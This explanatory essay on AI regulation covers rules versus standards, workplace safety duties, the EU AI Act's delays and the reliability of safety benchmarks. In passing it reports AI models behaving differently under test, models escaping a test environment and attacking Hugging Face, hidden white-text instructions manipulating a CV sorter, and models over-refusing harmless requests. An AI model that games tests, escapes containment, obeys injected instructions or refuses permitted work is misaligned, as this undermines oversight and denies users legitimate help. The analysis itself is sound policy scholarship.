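An employer who asks a lawyer whether a résumé screener is lawful is applying the law, just as a court does when it decides a case. Many thousands of employers face that question, which favours a precise rule for hiring software. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a vague standard could be cheaper for them. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. An employer who cannot afford a lawyer may guess.

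The calculation assumes that the rule, once written, stays useful. With 15 applications a year for four years, a rule that lasts the whole time costs 160 and the standard costs 320. But if the technology changes so fast that the rule needs rewriting every year, the rule costs 460. A precise rule can therefore be either the best or the worst option for AI, depending on how quickly it goes out of date.

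Court decisions can make a standard cheaper to apply. If the first ten applications cost 5 each but produce enough precedent to reduce the cost of later ones to 2, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard only after 50 applications instead of 20. But someone must first be willing to bring those early cases, and courts must hear them.

### Prescribing a design, a result or a way of managing

The drafter also has to choose what kind of requirement to impose. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three approaches, drawing on case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Technology-based (or design) regulation of food, for instance, would prescribe the equipment a factory uses. Performance-based regulation would set a maximum number of bacteria in the finished food. Management-based regulation would require the factory to find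 the points where contamination might occur, plan controls for them and keep records.

The right kind of rule depends on how similar the firms are and whether the regulator can measure the result. A design rule suits similar firms because one solution fits them all, and the regulator can check that they have adopted it even when the result is hard to measure. When the regulator can measure the result, a performance rule lets different firms reach it in different ways. A management rule suits cases where firms differ and the result is hard to measure.

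For ordinary products, a regulator can often use the first two approaches. It can require a screw on a toy's battery compartment or measure how far a car travels before it stops. With frontier models, lawmakers care most about preventing a catastrophe, and a year without one gives little evidence that a developer was careful. Developers also build their models differently from one another. This may be why SB 1047 required each developer to write its own safety and security protocol, which is management-based regulation.

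That approach gives the regulator more work. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator has to step in at several stages of production, and that nobody is quite sure what counts as "good management". A firm with complete paperwork may still have planned badly.

Any of the three can be vague or precise. "Have an adequate testing process" and "test every model before release and send the results to the regulator within 15 days" are both management rules. Official crash tests fix the speed of the collision and the injury readings allowed on the dummy, so they are better described as precise rules about results than as principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) instead gives crash testing as an example of regulation by principle, because car makers have to meet safety objectives.

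When a rule specifies results precisely, firms can design products to pass the test without achieving the intended result. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution mainly during them. An AI model may also behave differently under test without anyone planning it, as the digital organisms in Charles Ofria's simulation did.

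### Two vague duties that regulators enforce

American and British workplace regulators have enforced vague safety duties for decades, despite the common objection that nobody can enforce them.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on the general duty clause of a 1970 statute. The clause obliges every employer to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. In an OSHA letter, Fairfax (2003), in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*, lists what the agency has to prove:

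1. The employer exposed its own staff to a hazard in the workplace.
2. The hazard was recognised.
3. It was killing or seriously injuring people, or was likely to do so.
4. There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

These elements turn a general duty into questions that a court can answer. Safety News Alert's *OSHA general duty clause* explains that, under OSHA's manual for inspectors, a danger counts as recognized if the employer knew about it, its industry knew about it, or it is obvious from common sense. An employer who knew about a danger therefore cannot use the lack of a specific rule as a defense.

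OSHA uses the clause only where no specific standard covers the hazard, and an employer who complies with a specific standard normally satisfies the clause too. But an employer who knows that the standard gives inadequate protection must still deal with the hazard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. An AI law could work the same way, so that a developer that passed every required test would still be liable if its own staff had found a serious danger that the tests missed.

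However, a general duty is harder to enforce than a precise rule. According to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*, OSHA has to show that a remedy is feasible each time it uses the clause. With a specific standard, OSHA shows this once, when it writes the standard. An employer who contests a citation then has to explain why the prescribed remedy would not work. General duty citations are a small share of OSHA's total, and Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* gives the four-part test as one reason.

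The clause's scope also remains uncertain. After OSHA cited SeaWorld for letting trainers work in close contact with orcas during shows, a federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, and the company had to keep trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented because he thought it implausible that Congress had, without saying so, given the agency power to eliminate familiar parts of sport and entertainment, such as punt returns in American football. OSHA now agrees with him. In the Federal Register's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), it proposed to stop using the clause against hazards that are inseparable from a risky profession or performance.

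OSHA estimated that the change would affect only about 500 employers, but its reasoning could also apply to AI. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. An agency that used a one-line safety duty to block the release of a frontier model would invite the same challenge. The developer could also argue that the danger is inseparable from the product, since a model that can teach biology can teach some of it to someone who would misuse it. A US legislature that wants an agency to have this power should therefore grant it explicitly, even if it leaves the safety duty itself vague.

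The British duty has a different structure. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) notes that the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable". In the 1940s, a section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive.

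Lord Justice Asquith said that to be excused from averting a risk, the owner had to prove a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject a measure that costs £300,000 and prevents harm worth £100,000. Under Asquith's test the owner may still have to pay for it, because a cost three times the benefit is not necessarily grossly disproportionate.

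SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out a limitation of the case, which was a compensation claim that predated the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Even so, Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its approach to the modern duty on it. In guidance to its inspectors, HSE takes the view that the greater the risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit can be before the disproportion counts as gross, but it has no formula for the ratio. HSE ignores whether a particular firm can afford a measure, so a start-up could not use lack of money as an excuse. It also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

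In practice, inspectors seldom weigh risk against cost themselves. HSE says it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a firm does with relevant good practice, which already takes account of both. Firms have to evaluate a risk explicitly only where established practice doesn't make clear which controls they need. A habit doesn't count as good practice just because every firm in an industry shares it, and as technology improves, HSE has to keep reviewing what it accepts.

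### How much of this support AI has

The two duties work because employers and inspectors know most of the hazards, industries have established ways to control them, trained inspectors can visit, and courts have explained what the duties' wording means. AI has some of this support, but frontier models have much less of it than ordinary products do.

Many of the hazards are known. After the publicity over Kumma, toy makers can hardly claim not to know that chatbots may discuss knives with children. Frontier developers publish lists of the dangerous abilities they test for, which would be good evidence under the American test that they recognise those hazards. And since OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in 2026, no developer can call that kind of escape unforeseeable. Other hazards will be new, and a duty limited to recognised hazards would not cover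 them until someone noticed them.

Good practice is more developed in some areas than others. Many developers publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits. But for tests of dangerous abilities, Schuett and colleagues found in 2024 that best practices did not yet exist, so an inspector would have little to compare a developer's tests with. Testers also need skill in elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it tools, better prompts or extra training. A weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

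Inspectors are also scarce. A mine inspector can look at a roof, but someone inspecting an unreleased model needs access to it and enough expertise to judge the company's tests. Much of that expertise is inside the companies. The courts took 38 years after the Coal Mines Act to reach the Edwards judgment. Lawsuits under general law may clarify developers' duties sooner, but a court usually rules on harm that has already happened.

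A vague duty is enforceable when the hazards are known and the remedies agreed, but a legislature could then write a precise rule instead. Where both conditions are missing, as with the newest dangers of frontier models, a vague duty may be all that a legislature can write, and it will be at its weakest.

The British burden of proof would help because it falls on the developer, which knows far more about its model than the regulator does. Under an American-style clause, the regulator would have to prove that a useful remedy existed, whereas under the rule in Edwards, the developer would have to show why a further safeguard was not reasonably practicable. Uncertainty would then count against the developer. The rule would not supply the missing numbers, and HSE acknowledges that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences.

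### One frontier practice, question by question

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, offer a method for deciding how precise each requirement should be. They object to calling a whole body of law precise or vague, because its requirements may need different treatment. Their first set of questions sets an upper limit on precision:

- How well do people understand the risks?
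- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do the companies' incentives match the law's aim?

The other set helps decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. It covers who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how hard that is, whether those writing the details have suitable incentives, and whether the bodies above them can oversee their work.

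They apply the method to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. One is responsible capability scaling, in which a company writes a policy naming the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle without extra safeguards. In the policy, the company commits to testing for those abilities, sets out the safeguards for each one, and promises to pause development or release if it cannot put them in place.

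The risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, which argues against specifying these abilities and safeguards in law. It is also unclear what companies should do, since attempts to set thresholds are recent and experts disagree widely about which safeguards are adequate. Legal certainty matters less here than it would for small firms, because the few companies concerned are rich enough to cope with doubt. Competition pushes these companies to spend too little on safety, but Schuett and colleagues admit that this could favour either a vague rule or a precise one. Companies may interpret a vague duty in their own favour, or follow a precise one to the letter while defeating its purpose.

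No public body is ready to fill in the details either. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lack the companies' expertise and private information about the models, and the details may need updating faster than these bodies usually work. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the law should require each developer to maintain a scaling policy and should describe the policy's purpose and main parts. The companies would write the rest, and the regulator would oversee them. The law could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

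The same method gives a different answer for reporting, where the law can be quite specific. Governments have a fairly clear idea of what information they need from developers, and companies have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Rules for protecting models from theft fall in between. The details depend heavily on each company's systems, but national security experts already know a lot about stopping spies and thieves.

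The method has no set weights for its questions. Divergent incentives are a reason for precise rules on reporting, but for scaling policies the lack of knowledge outweighs them. Someone who trusted the companies less could answer every question the same way and still want firmer rules. Schuett and colleagues call the framework a coarse tool and say that a more precise approach might be better if any of their seven main assumptions is wrong.

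The most doubtful of these is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues propose that, before release, a developer might submit a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. A competent reviewer could reject a safety case that ignored known jailbreaks without knowing how to write a perfect one. Deciding whether a plausible case is good enough is much harder. HSE inspectors usually make that kind of judgement by comparing the case with good practice, which frontier AI lacks. Schuett and colleagues see this difficulty and want governments to build expertise urgently. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

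They expect the law to become more precise as good practices emerge. American nuclear regulation became less precise over time. Regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, but these did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and came to seem too burdensome, and from the 1990s regulators moved towards broader principles. Nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology. An AI regulator starts out knowing less than the industry, so it has more reason to keep its early numbers in documents it can change without a new statute.

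## Turning broad requirements into checkable ones: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to apply one set of requirements to many products and uses. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its duties were to start later. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes few or no requirements on most AI systems. Its most demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the product it is part of or how it is used. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

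EU lawmakers were therefore specific about which AI systems to regulate but wrote most of the requirements broadly. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, lists what every high-risk system needs: risk management, good data, logs, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The same requirements apply to AI used in lifts, credit scoring and exam marking. Lawmakers left standards bodies to work out the details that a company could follow and an inspector could check.

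### Two routes into the high-risk class

One route depends on how the AI is used. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, many of which are decisions about people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring borrowers, marking exams and identifying people remotely from their faces.

A firm that puts such a system on the market (the "provider" in the Act) can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk. Before selling it, the firm has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons. A program that converts CVs into a single file format might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

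The other route depends on the product. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product law provides for an outside body to check products of that kind.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. In a lift, a camera system that keeps the doors from closing on someone has a safety purpose. Software that decides where an empty lift should wait is only a convenience. Software that varies the lift's speed to save electricity has no safety purpose, but it still counts if a malfunction could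 injure passengers. Without this failure test, a company could leave the high-risk class by describing its software differently, because providers state the intended purpose themselves.

Lawmakers changed the definition because providers could not reliably tell from the old one whether their systems were safety components. The Commission also released draft guidelines on classification, which cover the thresholds, the role of human oversight and systems with many connected parts, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The guidelines came out nearly two years after the Act entered into force, so even deciding who had to comply was harder than it looks from the lists.

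Annex I also has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, on top of the product law. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft, so EU institutions have to work its requirements into the rules for those products.

| | Listed use (Annex III) | Product in Annex I, Section A | Product in Annex I, Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
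| Examples | CV sorting, credit scoring | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Aircraft; machinery since July 2026 |
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act | The AI Act, alongside the product law | The product's own law |
| Who checks | The provider, except for some biometric systems | Whoever checks the product | Whoever checks the product |
| Original start date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Depends on the product law |
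| Start date since July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | For machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

### Following accuracy from the legal text to the check

*Article 15* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. *Recital 74* (Mishcon de Reya), an explanatory passage in the Act, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, but neither text gives a number.

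A provider free to pick its own metric could truthfully declare a high score for a useless product. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about the 950 unsuitable applicants, so it is 95% accurate, but it is no use to an employer. A second program puts forward 100 people, 40 of them suitable. It is wrong about the 60 unsuitable people it chose and the 10 suitable ones it missed, so it is only 93% accurate, even though it gives the employer a much shorter list that includes most of the suitable applicants.

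Robustness and cybersecurity are even harder to define precisely. Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and to withstand outsiders who try to manipulate it. A CV sorter has a robustness problem if it ranks the same person differently when the CV arrives in another file format, and a cybersecurity problem if an applicant can reach the top by hiding instructions to the model in white text. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of these terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) finds that both call for resilience against disruptions to performance, and tries to connect the legal terms with what machine-learning researchers measure.

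Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into checkable ones. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and a joint committee of experts drafts it. National members comment and vote at a stage called the Enquiry, and normally vote again before publication. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

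A standard on accuracy could say which metrics suit which tasks, how many test cases a provider needs and how to report the results, but it could hardly set one pass mark for every use. A CV sorter that is wrong about 7% of applicants might be useful, but a lift whose doors failed to detect 7% of passengers would be dangerous.

The last step is the conformity assessment. The provider of a CV sorter does this itself, since among the listed uses only some biometric systems can need an outside body. The lift maker follows the procedure in the lift law, and whoever assesses the lift also checks whether its AI meets the Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside body if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission,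 that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Until those documents exist, the manufacturer must pay for an outside assessment.

Passing any of these checks may require help from another company. A small firm that builds its CV sorter on a general-purpose model, for example, cannot easily find out how the model behaves under attack. The Act obliges the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the smaller firm needs to comply. If a company turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The 2026 amendment made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. These rules go some way towards giving each firm in the chain a duty of its own, though the provider of an ordinary system can avoid the second duty by clearly specifying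 beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### The standards come late

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the organisations also missed.

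In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the Enquiry vote on a draft was positive, they would skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that critics saw the plan as a threat to consensus, because it also relied on a smaller group of drafters. The objection has some weight, because a company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the drafters are in effect deciding what the statute requires. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the work became more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards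 for AI* (2026). During her inquiry, she had questioned the Commission about secrecy and about who takes part in the drafting, according to the European Ombudsman.

The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision to list it became applicable, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published ones include reports on subjects such as environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but as of October, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act.

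EN 18286 covers how an AI provider in any sector should set up and maintain a quality management system, including documentation and control over the AI's whole life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, helped to write it and argued for clear requirements. The standard is useful because an auditor can now ask a maker of CV sorters and a maker of lifts for the same kinds of evidence. But it is management-based regulation, with the weakness that Coglianese and Lazer described. An auditor can use it to check that a provider has a procedure for testing accuracy, but not to decide whether 93% accuracy is enough.

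For that, the provider needs a standard on Article 15, and this work is much further behind. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from Germany's standards body, DIN, covers accuracy and robustness in one planned document, which drafters began in September 2025. According to DIN, work on separate documents for accuracy and robustness began on 4 August 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request. Splitting the subject may produce better standards, but it doesn't suggest that either is almost finished.

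Cybersecurity is further along. CEN and CENELEC sent a draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their members for the Enquiry in May 2026. Providers can also comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law that sets security requirements for digital products in general. A high-risk system that meets those requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that its official declaration of conformity covers them. There is no similar general law for accuracy, because what counts as a mistake depends on the system's task.

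Product makers cannot use EN 18286 to qualify for the cheaper route either. That route requires standards for the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Article 17.

### Sixteen months more, and longer for some

By early 2026 companies were facing an August deadline without the standards they were supposed to use. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of member states followed on 29 June. The regulation, dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for listed uses were due to apply.

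The requirements for listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council blame late standards and guidance, and member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much. The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

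For some systems the postponement could last much longer. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that is already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, one unit on the market is enough, so a company that sells its first AI-equipped lift in July 2028 can keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Software providers will probably benefit less, since they tend to change their products often. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redesigning finished products, but it also gives them a reason to put products on sale before the deadline and to delay improvements after it.

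### Why machinery left

Negotiators struggled most over products that already had safety laws. Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that talks broke down over these products in late April 2026, before Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early May.

A forklift truck might have an AI system that detects people and applies the emergency brake. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, its manufacturer has to show that the truck meets essential health and safety requirements. The AI Act would have added requirements for the brake, including risk management, documentation and quality management. Parts of the machinery industry lobbied for simpler compliance, arguing that the two laws duplicated each other. This was partly true. For example, the bodies that check products needed a designation under each law, and the Omnibus now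 gives them a single application procedure where the product law allows for one. There was also a risk that the two laws, or the standards under them, would end up setting different requirements for the same brake.

Lawmakers accepted the complaint for machinery and moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery gets its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

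The regulation's preamble does not make a very convincing case for treating machinery differently. One passage defends the AI Act against the charge of duplication, saying that it deals with dangers particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and that companies can cover these in their existing risk and quality systems. A later passage says that the Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps" and cites the "specific nature" of machinery, but does not explain why a forklift should be treated differently from a lift. The lobbying probably contributed to the different treatment.

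Other products got a more limited concession. Where a product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can lift the matching requirement in the AI Act for that product, as long as overall protection does not fall. It has until August 2027 to specify the cases. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) names medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft as sectors where this mechanism could apply. According to Köver, the consumer organisation BEUC thinks that the machinery exemption weakens consumer protection and that this mechanism gives the Commission a back door for deregulation.

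The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the gap left by the machinery exemption. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift driver whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault, because the system kept no record. They point out that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on data, bias and quality management. They are not reassured that AI Act standards may be used in the meantime, because a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement that already exists.

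They are right about the standards, because a presumption that a forklift meets the AI requirements of the Machinery Regulation has little value before those requirements exist. But other products are waiting too. The Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to any product in Section A until 2 August 2028, so if the Commission is on time, forklifts will get their AI rules no later than lifts, which are in Section A. General machinery law continues to apply to forklifts in the meantime.

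The requirements for lifts will take effect on the date in the law without further action. Those for forklifts will take effect only once the Commission has adopted a delegated act and Parliament and the Council have let it through, so they will be delayed if the Commission is late. Ståhl and Romani also worry about what the delegated act will contain. The Commission has to provide protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which leaves it some room to weaken a requirement while transferring it. But it must carry over the rules on logs, so the new requirements ought to provide the record missing in their example.

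The move could even improve protection, because rules for machines could specify the distance and light level at which an emergency brake must detect a person, and an inspector could test that in a warehouse. But if the Commission merely copies "an appropriate level of accuracy" into the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers will face the same vague requirement later, under a different law.

### Slow, or impossible?

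In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act is overregulation and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

This criticism is mostly right for a company that sells CV sorters. The text of Article 15 is unchanged, and the company has sixteen more months to work out what it means. The criticism fits machinery badly, since a whole industry left the directly applicable regime. The Omnibus also provides modest but real relief by extending simplified technical documentation from small firms to somewhat larger ones, and simplified quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

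Parliament presents the package as help for companies that leaves the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach intact. Defenders of the original Act go further, and Ståhl and Romani argue that it already had ways to prevent duplicated paperwork. Raposo and the lawmakers agree that companies were in difficulty, but Raposo thinks the requirements are too demanding, while the lawmakers think the requirements are sound and companies lacked the standards and authorities they needed to meet them. It is hard to tell who is right before the standards exist, because nobody can work out the cost of reaching an unspecified "appropriate" level. If companies still struggle once they have usable standards, Raposo's explanation will be much more plausible.

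The delay is also only weak evidence that broad requirements cannot work. British courts took 38 years to reach the Edwards judgment on mine safety, while CEN and CENELEC completed their first standard for the AI Act in a little over three. Drafters can write down established practice where it exists, but in 2023 much of AI had little of it.

Of the standards being written for the Act, quality management came first, and a firm can organise its records and responsibilities in much the same way whatever it makes. The accuracy standard is among the late ones, and the right level of accuracy depends on the product. More time will probably produce a good general standard for measuring accuracy, but it is unlikely to produce one for how much accuracy is enough. Somebody has to decide that separately for CV sorters, lift doors and forklift brakes.

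EU lawmakers seem to be moving in this direction. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These could work like the layered standards that already exist for other products. The AI requirements for machinery will be in the machinery law itself. So the broad requirements may end up serving mainly as a list of subjects that every product's rules have to cover, such as data, logs and oversight, while people who know the product set the required levels.

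The listed uses are harder to fit into this plan, because many of them are not covered by a product law that could supply the missing level. If the accuracy standard is not ready by 2 December 2027, each provider of a CV sorter will have to choose a metric, decide what level is appropriate and be ready to defend both to a national authority. By Kaplow's reasoning, leaving this rule vague is expensive because so many firms will have to answer the same question.

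## Choosing a test that shows compliance

To show that its product is 93% accurate, the maker of a CV sorter needs a test whose result a national authority can rely on. According to Wang and colleagues, policymakers came to expect tests of task-specific AI to be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. Such a test measures how well the system does a defined job, covers the system's intended uses, and gives the same result when independent evaluators run it.

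A program that only sorts CVs can have a test like this. Its developer trains it on some past applications with known outcomes, then checks how often it correctly predicts the outcomes of the rest. Anyone with the same data and metric can repeat the check. But if past recruiters were biased, a program that copies them will score well. Wang and colleagues accept that even task-specific systems still have technical and institutional problems.

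A general-purpose model has no defined job. Its main training teaches it to predict words, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that look little like the work people later give it. Deployers then change its behaviour with their own instructions and further training. Wang and colleagues think California's SB 1047 had this weakness, because it would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could reasonably cause critical harm, when nobody yet knew how people would use it. This criticism would be convincing for a harm like unfair hiring, but it is less so for the weapons the bill was mostly about, since a developer can decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

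### Where safety benchmarks fall short

Many safety benchmarks count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which is easy to measure but a poor target. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research, where a good model refuses the dangerous requests and answers the rest. One of its measures is Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of both has a J of zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the comparison, but its J was close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J.

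A law that set a minimum refusal rate would have favoured Kimi K2.6, and other developers could have complied by making their models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless questions that sounded borderline.

A score may also hold only for the questions in the benchmark. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often models wrongly refused harmless questions on two benchmarks. Several did so much more often on one of them, apparently because alarming words set off refusals. One harmless question was how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. *SSP-Bench* compared rankings from fixed questions with rankings from newly generated ones, and only three models kept their exact place.

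Benchmarks usually rely on a second AI model, the judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful, so reproducing a result depends partly on the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each set to grade the same answers from six models to 400 requests. Depending on the instructions, the share of answers it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from 4.8% to 21.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a law had allowed at most 15%, Sonnet would have passed under six sets of instructions and failed under the other six.

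Some results were much steadier. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of the six models every time, and GPT-4.1's score varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Scores for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, but scores for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3, which is reassuring for laws about catastrophic risk. Zhang concludes that the benchmarks are under-specified, but leaves open whether they are inaccurate, since nobody has checked which instructions give the best judgements. A regulator could fix the under-specification by publishing the judge and its exact instructions along with the pass mark. Everyone would then get roughly the same score, but it might still be inaccurate.

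### Why a crash test predicts more

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI benchmarks with crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand the same crash at any lower speed, because they know that the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. At 50 km/h, the car has to absorb only a quarter as much energy. One test therefore covers the slower crashes too. Regulators still test side impacts separately, because a car with a strong front may have weak doors.

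Nobody has a comparable theory for language models. An evaluator cannot rank requests by severity and infer that a model will refuse them all because it refuses the most severe one. Even changes to a request that mean nothing to a human reader can alter the model's answer.

Stanovsky and colleagues measured this with AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. They chose 160 requests, ten from each of 16 categories, and used software to write each one in 20 ways, changing the introductory phrases, punctuation and capital letters but not the dangerous content. Eleven open models responded to every version, and GPT-4o-mini graded the 35,200 responses. One model, Qwen2-7B, gave advice on smuggling cocaine after one polite introduction and refused after another.

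The safety score varied between wordings by at least 5% for most models and by as much as 20% for Mixtral 8x7B. On a test of 160 requests, 5 percentage points is eight requests. These figures compare the best and worst of 20 wordings, so two wordings picked at random would usually differ by less. Some of the variation may come from the judge. The models were also small, mostly between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all are now old.

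Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a similar test on five stronger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these too are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers gave the models 370 harmful requests in a standard English wording and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. No rewording was consistently more dangerous, and the average rate of unsafe answers changed little.

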